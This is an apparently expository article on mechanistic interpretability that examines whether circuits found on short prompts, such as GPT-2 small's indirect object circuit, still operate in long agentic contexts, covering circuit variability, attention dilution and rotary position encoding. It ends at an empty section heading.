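# Whether circuits found on short prompts still operate deep into long agentic contexts

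## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to still operate in a long context?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through the workings of its internal parts. In language models, researchers often look for a circuit, which is a small set of model components and the connections between them that together produce one particular behaviour. They have found most circuits on short prompts, often a single sentence built from a template, because a short prompt is easy to vary one word at a time. But language models increasingly work as agents, reading file contents, command output and their own earlier steps, and their context can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Whether a circuit found on short prompts still explains what a model does in a long context is an empirical question, but it is hard to state precisely because "still operates" and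 "long" can each mean several things.

### Components, directions and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. It compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, giving more to those whose keys match the query better. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. If x is the residual stream entering an attention layer and h₁(x), h₂(x), … are the outputs of that layer's heads, the stream leaves as x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … Because the layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can remove one head's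 contribution and see what changes.

Some research looks for concepts instead of components. Activations are the values inside the model during a run, and a direction is a line in activation space along which the model appears to encode a concept. A feature is an interpretable unit of representation, usually a direction that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect some property of the input or output from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering gives better evidence of use, because the researcher adds a direction to the activations during a run and checks whether the behaviour changes.

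### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is old, but the analysis is still a good worked example, and researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to test sparse features in the same model.

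A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is 14 tokens if each word and the comma count as one. The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's logit difference, which is its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

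At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. Induction heads provide the same information less directly. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and reads what followed it. It can do this here because previous token heads have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read the result from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which turns their attention away from both Johns. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy her name to the output. The rest of the 26 heads are negative name movers, which write against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge, and backup name movers, which take over only when the regular ones are missing.

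These claims depend on interventions. In activation patching, a researcher replaces activations in one run with those from another to see which ones change the output. Wang and colleagues used a more precise version, path patching, which replaces only what one head passes to chosen later components. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that path had mattered. They also used ablation, which means switching a component off or replacing its output with an average. They averaged over three-name prompts from the same template, which preserved the grammar while removing the information about which name was repeated. This procedure requires every prompt from a template to have the same kind of word in the same place, which is one of several assumptions that don't hold in an agent's run.

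"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit as a whole by ablating every head outside it. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The paper also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, since the removal should affect a complete circuit and the model equally. This held for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect. The best-known circuit in the field was therefore already an incomplete account at 14 tokens, so tests in long contexts should not demand a level of completeness that it lacked on short prompts.

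### What "still operates" can mean

Suppose a much larger model contains a circuit like this one, and the sentence about Mary and John appears 90,000 tokens into an agent's run. A researcher could check whether the name mover heads still attend to "Mary" and copy her name, or remove those heads and see whether the prediction still changes. The researcher could also check whether the label "name mover" still describes what the heads copy, since in this setting they might copy file paths and variable names as well. Inaccurate labels are a bigger problem for features and directions, because the label is most of what a researcher has. If a feature was labeled "repeated name" based on short sentences but also responds to every repeated line in an error log, its activity 90,000 tokens in doesn't show that a name was repeated.

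These checks can disagree even in GPT-2 small. On ordinary prompts, the three name mover heads copy names to the output, and patching their direct paths to the output causes a large drop. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The knockout alone would make the name movers look nearly irrelevant, even though their behavior on ordinary prompts suggests they are essential. A null result from an ablation deep in an agent's run would be ambiguous in the same way, because the component may have stopped mattering or something else may have compensated for its removal.

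A researcher who carried over the label "continues repeated patterns" would have the right induction heads but misdescribe what they contribute to this task. The heads do look back to the token after the first "John", as induction heads should, and on random repeated sequences they copy what came next. The behaviour also depends on them, since corrupting the position information that they and the duplicate token heads supply weakens it at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. But in this task, where predicting "went" again would be useless, their output points to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat.

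### What an agent reads

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and executing the actions the model specifies. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model receives on one such call. It starts with a system prompt and descriptions of the available tools, followed by the user's request. The system prompt contains standing instructions, which run to several hundred lines in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When the model calls a tool, the agent software runs it, appends the result to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. By then, the user may have typed very little of the context. In the GitHub sessions that *AgentLogs* (2026) covers, cloud coding agents made 45.6 tool calls per session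 on average, about 40% of them file operations and 37% shell commands.

The most detailed figures on the length of such contexts come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code from 43 developers. At the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. The earlier text alone was roughly 8,500 times the length of the prompt about Mary and John. For Claude Code, its 99th percentile was 918,000 tokens. These figures count every step equally, so the longest sessions dominate them, and the median session had only 15 steps triggered by a tool result. The developers were also recording their own research work. Still, other papers report contexts in the same range. *TokTier* (2026) puts the median at 86,000 tokens for Codex and 123,000 for Claude Code. Outside coding,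 *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median context in Microsoft's Deep Research product grew from about 10,000 to 68,000 tokens by the 30th model call.

Larger token counts usually measure something other than context length. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding agent. That total probably counts the history again each time the model re-reads it. If so, the average is about 52,000 tokens per turn, and the attention heads never process 8 million tokens at once.

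The model's context may not contain the whole history of a long session. Every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can take in at one time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 10 million, but agents still fill them, or shorten the text earlier to save money and keep the model accurate. Tirmazi and colleagues call this shortening compaction: the agent keeps a selection of its history or replaces the history with a summary, and later summaries build on earlier ones. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers from Anthropic, also describes a lighter method, which replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call. By default, clearing old tool results starts at 100,000 tokens and summarising at 150,000.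 Of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 9.7% were compacted at least once, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. Safety testers also work with shortened histories. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software can summarise, edit or trim them, according to its guide, *Compaction*.

A model can therefore be deep into a run without being deep into a context. After a compaction, it may be on its two-hundredth step with a short context. If the summary reads "a customer bought a drink", the tokens "Mary" and "John" are no longer there for any head to attend to. The model would then fail to name Mary even though its name mover heads still work.

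### Length, competing items and content

As an agent's context grows, it gains more tokens, more competing items, and more content that changes the task or the model's role. Competing items are other tokens, entities or instructions that a mechanism must tell apart from its target. Content that changes the task or role could be a correction from the user, a failed attempt, or an instruction inside a web page. In the running example, a thousand words about the weather would add tokens but no names. A guest list of the same length would also add names that the name mover heads must tell apart from the correct one. A single line asking for the giver's name would reverse the correct answer but add few tokens.

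In real runs, a longer context nearly always contains more near-copies of the same text, so length and repetition are hard to separate. This is partly because the text arrives in many short tool results. *TurnCost* (2026) reports that the median tool result was between 118 and 286 tokens long, depending on the model and the agent software. A context of 100,000 tokens can therefore hold several hundred results, many of them near-copies of one another, such as the same file before and after an edit or two failures of the same test.

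An experiment that Wang and colleagues designed for another purpose shows how to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control, the inserted sentence came from the same templates but mentioned John. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and errors fell to 0.4%. The extra tokens were practically the same in both versions, so length cannot explain the drop in performance, but the repetition of "Mary" can, because the circuit identifies the right name by detecting which one is a duplicate. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original prompts did not contain, and Wang and colleagues say they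 do not fully understand what happened. It is quite possible that the circuit was still suppressing repeated names, which hurts performance when the right name is repeated too.

Without such a control, people tend to blame length, and the popular term "context rot" encourages this. Isabella He uses it for a decline in recall as the number of tokens rises. Li and colleagues also apply it to a model that can solve a problem from a clean start but fails after reading its own flawed reasoning, which could happen in a context of a few hundred tokens.

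Probes on agents run into the same difficulty. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a model's hidden state just before each action. One probe predicted where another language model had judged that the history needed condensing. It scored 0.831 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the context length and the number of turns scored 0.751, about three quarters as far above chance, so much of the probe's score might come from length alone. Another probe predicted whether the agent needed to recall earlier evidence. It scored 0.765, compared with only 0.552 for length and turns, so it clearly picks up something besides length. The paper claims only that the probes predict these needs, not that the model acts on what they detect.

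To attribute a change in a circuit to length, an experiment has to hold other factors fixed. It would keep the instruction and the sentence about Mary and John the same while adding increasing amounts of filler, which is text that lengthens a prompt without changing the task. The filler would contain no names. A second series would fix the token count and increase the number of names, and a third would fix both and change what the surrounding text requires the model to do. Filler is never perfectly neutral, so it helps to try several kinds. The experiment also needs several short prompts, because circuits vary even between short prompts for the same task, and with only one as a baseline, that variation could be mistaken for an effect of length.

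## How much do circuits already differ between short prompts for the same task?

Two short prompts for the same task can produce circuits with quite different heads and connections. In GPT-2 small, swapping the order of two names is enough to cause this. But circuits with different components can still perform the same computation. Recent studies reach different conclusions partly because some compare the components, some compare the effect of changing a component on the output, and some compare the algorithm the components carry out.

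### The same heads where the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually chose the right name even when both names repeated, although the indirect object circuit should fail on such prompts because it suppresses whichever name repeats. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the prompt and, in a longer version, adding another sentence so that "Mary" occurred three times. On 200 prompts of each kind, the model's logit difference was 3.48 with one "Mary", 2.12 with two and 1.23 with three. With two, the model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

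On the altered prompts, the published circuit alone did better than the full model, with logit differences of 2.72 and 3.17. This was an artifact of the test. On ordinary prompts only "John" repeats, so the published circuit has connections that carry the repetition of "John" but none for "Mary". Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages therefore erased the repetition of "Mary", which left the circuit with only the wrong name to suppress. A long context offers many more chances for this mistake. If it contains fifty names and the test averages away forty-eight of them, the circuit may appear to work while solving a much easier problem than the full model does.

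Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each kind of altered prompt. Each search found the same 26 heads and no others. The original circuit has 110 connections. The circuit for prompts with two Marys had 10 more, which carry information from the second "Mary", and the circuit for three Marys had another 10, which carry information from the third. These extra connections make the answer worse because they lead the model to suppress the right name too. They still belong in the circuit, since the full model has the same weakness. With them, each circuit reproduced a little under 80% of the model's logit difference.

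It is only partly clear how the model still tends to choose "Mary". One S-inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but two others attended mostly to "John", which may explain why the model still favors the right answer. The model also did better when the right name came first, and a previous token head in layer 2 attended mainly to whichever name came first. The circuit had the same heads after the prompt changed, but the published algorithm could no longer explain the answer.

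### When the circuit changes with the prompt

A circuit that describes the average over many prompts can hide differences between them. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They wrote 3,000 indirect object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and ran them on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M. Their method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components that the head needs to attend strongly to a given token. The method requires one ordinary run of the model and no activation patching.

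None of the three models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and design, they grouped by wording, so prompts about people "working at" a place produced different circuits from prompts about people "commuting to" it. Gemma-2 2B followed neither pattern closely. Controlling for name order, as the GPT-2 small result would suggest, would therefore miss the differences due to wording in Pythia.

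The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues compared the signals that pass between components as well as the components themselves. One of the original name mover heads in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both groups but uses very different signals to find it. When the right name comes second, as "Mary" does in "John and Mary", four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to find it. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, so the head relies on broader cues about parallel structure. These descriptions of the signals were written by a language model, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma had a description that passed a statistical check, so the descriptions are less reliable than the finding that the signals differ.

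A more direct test is to take the circuit from one kind of prompt and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. On the indirect object task, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 3 of 21 pairs. The one-way results are hard to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues point out, one mechanism might contain the other or the two might only overlap.

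One of the reported drops in faithfulness is especially relevant to agents, whose contexts contain long lists of files and results. It occurred on a task where the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Pooling different prompts when searching for a circuit can combine separate mechanisms into what looks like one. Using an equal mix of addition and box questions, Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and 70% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in just one of the two single-task circuits. Pooling short and long prompts could likewise produce a circuit that works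 on both because it contains two mechanisms.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) comes closer to testing length. Sun gave Gemma-2 2B problems that add two numbers of one to eight digits each, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun scored every connection by how much ablating it changed the model's performance, then measured how well the rankings correlated between combinations. With a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the problems formed about five groups, such as those with two equally long numbers and those with a longer first number. With a cutoff of 0.4, they formed one group, so the number of circuits depends on the cutoff.

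Accuracy did differ between the groups, in some cases by more than 20% depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Sun argues that a model with a separate procedure for each input length must fail past some length because its capacity is finite. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't isolate length, since longer numbers also require more carrying.

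### Different circuits for the same computation

Some of this variation may come from the search for circuits rather than from the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each model and each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits, each from fresh prompts, for 75 in all.

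Depending on the model, circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 39% to 80%, and the gap within any one model was about three percentage points at most. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appeared even when nothing about the task had changed, so the limited overlap between bands is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

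To test whether the other connections mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added those that appeared for only one band to the core that all five conditions shared. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band. The same tests can detect real specialisation, since they did find a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory.

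The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from more common words.

These results don't refute the studies that found real differences. There is little reason to expect a copying mechanism to change with the rarity of the words. There is more reason to expect a change when the order of the names changes, because a cue for the second item of a pair cannot pick out the first. In the experiments of Rai and colleagues, a similar copying task was also the only one whose circuits worked in both directions for every pair. Copying is probably fairly stable across short prompts,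 while tasks with several routes to the answer probably are not.

### Does the type of attention matter?

GPT-2 small and the Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which each head computes its own queries, keys and values. A value is the information a head can copy from a token. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values. Most large models now use this design or a similar one.

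Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and concluded that grouped-query attention makes circuits more stable. The relevant test used two sets of simple facts, such as the capital of France. One set contained all the facts a given model knew, and the other only the easier ones that every model in its family knew. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until accuracy fell by 80%. In Pythia-6.9B, this took 4 heads on the full set and 93 on the easier one, and the most important heads changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it took one ablation on either set, and the most important head stayed the same.

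The evidence for this is weak. The two model families differ in training data and prompt format as well as attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. The easier facts made up 70% of the full set for Qwen2.5-7B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B, so the Qwen test changed the inputs much less than the Pythia test did. Ablating a shared set of keys and values also disrupts every query head that uses it.

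In the two larger Qwen models, the critical component was in the first layer for both facts and indirect objects. Removing it may have damaged the processing of any prompt. If so, the component would look equally important in a context of 100,000 tokens, whether or not the circuit for the task still operated there.

### One mechanism in many tasks

The best evidence for stability comes from mechanisms that appear in unrelated tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches.

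The model can also infer an unstated length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will have the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues patched activations from the closing marks of strings of 10 to 24 characters into the closing marks of two strings of 30 to 50 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The keys and queries of the three heads have the same geometric arrangement that earlier work found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, when it was deciding where to break a line.

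To find other uses for the heads, the researchers built probes from the heads' output near the end of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, file hashes and table cells. This is weaker evidence than the patching because it shows only that the activations are similar, not that the model needs the heads there, and because the researchers chose the examples by hand. They also cut the text into chunks of 368 tokens, so the result is more about variety of content than length. Still, hashes and aligned tables are common in tool output, and a mechanism that operates both there and in a request for a ten-word sentence is more likely to keep working in an agent's context than one that changes with name order.

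### Which comparison matters for long contexts

Lists of components are poor evidence of whether two prompts use the same computation. In the copying task, the lists changed even though the computation apparently didn't. The list of heads stayed the same in the prompts with two Marys, but the published algorithm no longer explained the answer. Overlap also does little to predict whether a circuit will transfer. Rai and colleagues report a median overlap of 0.54 for circuits that worked in both directions and 0.55 for those that worked in only one.

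Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws a similar distinction for comparisons between models. Two heads may correspond in function or in position, among other possibilities. In Trott's test on Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a consistent stage of training but in less consistent positions. Between two prompts in one model, a head's position is fixed, so we need to check whether its function stays the same.

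The algorithm matters most for long contexts, because researchers study circuits on short prompts to predict what the model will do in contexts that nobody has examined. Knowing that certain heads suppress whichever name repeats lets a researcher predict how they will act on a log file in which two names repeat, while knowing only that the same 26 heads are active does not. Nobody can observe an algorithm directly, so the evidence has to come from causal effects. A researcher can change the same piece of information, such as which name repeats, in a short prompt and a long one, and check whether the change reaches the output through heads that do the same job.

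The baseline needs repeated circuit searches on the same kind of prompt, as well as several short prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits for the same short copying task shared only 39% of their connections on average, so a 37% overlap between a short-prompt circuit and a long-prompt circuit would not be evidence of a change. A circuit can also fail when the question is about the eighth object in a list instead of the first, so the target should stay at the same position in the list as the prompt grows.

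## What does a longer context do to attention itself?

An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can attend to, so each added token leaves less for the others. A head that gives "Mary" most of its attention in a short prompt may give that token very little in a long one, even if its query matches the name equally well. The size of the drop depends on how the other tokens score, how the model represents distance, and whether the head can attend to the added text at all.

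### How attention dilutes

The match between the query and an earlier token's key is a number, the token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum for all tokens, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the context has n tokens, the target's score is higher than the others by Δ, and the other n − 1 tokens all have the same score. The target's weight is then

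1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 8, each competitor gets about a three-thousandth of the target's attention. Nineteen such competitors barely reduce the target's weight, but 99,999 of them together get about 34 times as much attention as the target. This loss of attention to many weak competitors is called attention dilution. To hold the target's weight at 0.9, the lead Δ has to be ln(9(n − 1)), which rises by about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer.

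| Tokens in context | Target's weight when Δ = 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 13.7 |

In a real context, most tokens probably score far below the target, but a few come close, and those few matter much more. If ten of the tokens in the 1,000-token context are near-copies of the target and score only 0.5 below it, the target's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.14. Adding ordinary filler would reduce the weight as much only once the context reached about 19,000 tokens. Near-copies are common in an agent's context, so they may dilute attention more than length does.

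Hayase and Karakida (2026) generalize this point in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. They count the tokens whose scores lie within a distance t of the top score, including the top token itself, and call this number N(t). They define Λ as the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all positive t, so a large Λ means that many tokens have scores close to the top. They then multiply all the scores by a number β, with higher values making attention sharper. They prove that if β becomes negligible compared with Λ as the context grows, the two largest weights become indistinguishable. If β becomes far larger than Λ, one token takes practically all the attention. With equal competitors, Λ is ln n/Δ, so β has to grow with the logarithm of length. Other patterns of scores require β to grow faster or slower, so token count alone doesn't determine how badly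 a head's attention dilutes.

### Does every head lose its focus eventually?

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that ordinary softmax attention over the whole context must disperse if the context grows long enough. A model has a finite vocabulary, and its layers produce bounded activations from bounded inputs, so the attention scores in any head have fixed upper and lower limits. If those limits are δ apart, no token in a context of n tokens can have a weight above e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

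How soon that happens depends on δ, the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, but the largest values were 14.78 and 32.74, respectively. In a file of that length, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. With a spread of 14.78, a head could still give one token up to 96% of its attention at 100,000 tokens. With 32.74, the bound has no effect until the context exceeds 100 trillion tokens. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the sharpest heads, which circuits may well depend on, lose their focus at the lengths agents reach.

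The paper also reports results for a small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. This is a clear case of a learned mechanism failing on larger inputs, but the number of items isn't the only cause. The extra items came from the same distribution as the originals, so larger sets also contained more items close to the maximum, which accounts for some of the decline.

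### Sharpening attention as the context grows

One remedy is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tried this on translation. The scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s ln n, where s is a learned parameter and n is the context length.

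In the example above, suppose the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 it is 1.67, which raises the target's lead from 8 to 13.3 and its weight from 0.03 to 0.86. But if ten near-copies trail the target by 0.5, the multiplier raises that lead only to 0.83, and the target's weight is 0.18. Logarithmic scaling can largely undo the effect of filler, but it does much less against close competitors because the target's score is only slightly higher than theirs before scaling.

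Retrieval tests support the remedy. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested whether a model called HypeNet could find a planted fact in increasingly long texts. Without scaling, the model maintained its performance only over a limited range of lengths. A constant multiplier of 1.5 extended that range, and a logarithmic multiplier extended it further. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that logarithmic scaling helped with almost every position-encoding method it tested, although the choice of method still mattered. Dilution and the encoding of distance therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

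Recent models use such scaling. Meta's Llama 4 applies it in the layers that attend to the full context, according to Hugging Face (2025), which hosts the model. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral models that use it, along with a change to their position encoding, to extend the context from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. There is no agreed formula, though. When Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length, it predicted text best with a multiplier that grew roughly as the square of ln n, or slightly faster. When they let a small GPT model learn its own multiplier for each position, the multiplier grew roughly as the square root of ln n. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) instead adjusts scores according to each token's distance.

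This means that the same head can, by design, attend more or less sharply at position 100,000 than at position 20. An attention pattern measured on a short prompt therefore doesn't show how much the gap between the head's highest attention score and the others will widen in a long one.

### How rotary encoding represents distance

A head also needs to know where tokens are. Most of the recent models in this section use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which works as follows. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each pair has its own speed. When the head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions. As Zhou, Li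 and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, write it out, a pair with speed θ contributes

a cos(θd) + b sin(θd)

to the score, where d is the distance and a and b depend on the content of the query and key.

This helps a circuit that operates within one sentence. The two Johns are the same distance apart whether the sentence begins at token 10 or token 90,000, so the rotations affect the scores between them in the same way. GPT-2 small instead has a learned vector for each absolute position and none beyond position 1,024, so it can't run on the long version.

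With the original RoPE settings and 128 numbers per query, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. A fast pair is useful to a previous token head because its contribution changes sharply when the distance changes by one, but it is little use to a head that looks for a name at an unknown distance. A slow pair suits that head better because it hardly turns over a short prompt, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero et al., 2024) found this pattern in Gemma 7B, where positional heads used the fast pairs and the slow pairs appeared to carry meaning.

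The slow pairs still turn, however, and their rotation grows with distance. At 1,000 tokens the slowest pair has turned by less than 7 degrees. At about 27,000 it has made half a turn, and a content match that would raise the score at short distances lowers it instead. Barbero and colleagues made the general point that slow rotation lets a head ignore distance only up to a limit. So a head's target can lose its lead in score over filler because it is far away, regardless of how many tokens compete with it.

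Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence that long-range retrieval depends mainly on content. They studied retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from far back in the context, in the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. For each head, they trained a small projection that compresses queries and keys from 128 numbers to 16 before any rotation, so it has no information about position. The projection still identified over 90% of the tokens that mattered to the heads, which would be unlikely if the heads relied heavily on exact distance.

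Methods for extending a model's context mostly slow the rotation. One raises the base, a constant that sets the rotation speeds. Increasing it from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the slowest turn from 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million. Another, YaRN, slows the slowly rotating pairs, barely changes the fast ones, and rescales the attention scores. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes the rescaling as a way to smooth attention, but Hayase and Karakida's account implies that it sharpens it, because the multiplier on the scores grows with length.

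*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what can happen without such a change. The developers extended a model's context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in several ways and compared the results on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that can be generated at any length. When they continued training on longer text but kept the original rotation speeds, performance collapsed past about 32,000 tokens. A formatting problem lowered some scores in every run, so the comparison between runs is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. That comparison ties the collapse to the position settings, which the developers varied.

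Experiments should keep these settings the same for short and long prompts. If a researcher finds a circuit with the original speeds and then switches on YaRN for the long prompts, the attention scores change even between tokens in the same sentence, so the result no longer isolates the effect of length.

### Sinks and local attention

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first few tokens, regardless of their content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) describes this pattern and calls these tokens attention sinks. It reports that models restricted to a window of recent text broke down once the first tokens dropped out of the window, and that keeping four of them largely fixed the problem.

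Dilution may also weaken attention sinks. Suppose an idle head's sink scores 8 higher than every other token. By the same formula, the sink gets 75% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 3% at 100,000, so a head that did almost nothing on a short prompt would now write a blend of the whole context into the residual stream. Real heads may avoid this, since the prediction comes from a simple model, but it suggests that researchers should check whether idle heads stay idle as well as whether active ones still work. Sinks also make attention to a system prompt harder to interpret, because the first tokens of an agent's context belong to the system prompt and a head may attend to them without using the instructions.

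Other heads can't attend to most of a long context. In three of every four layers, Llama 4 divides the text into blocks of 8,192 tokens, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own block. The remaining layers attend to the whole context but have no rotary encoding. If a block ends just before the second "John" in the sentence about the drink, no head at that position in the block-limited layers can attend to the first "John", however well the two match. Only the full-context layers could detect the repetition directly. If the sentence falls inside one block, the block-limited layers handle it normally, and a hundred thousand tokens in earlier blocks take none of their attention. Moving a prompt by a few tokens could therefore change which heads detect the repetition, and a researcher might easily mistake this for an effect of length.

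Many heads that can attend to the whole context hardly use it. Zhou and colleagues classed about 15% of the heads in Qwen3-Coder as retrieval heads and restricted the rest to the first 4 tokens and the most recent 8,192. They also limited the retrieval heads to a selection of tokens while the model generated text. After some retraining, the model averaged 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. An older method with the same share of retrieval heads scored 85.1 without retraining. Most heads in this model apparently don't need the distant text, so dilution by distant filler should be a minor problem for them.

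### How much the heads differ

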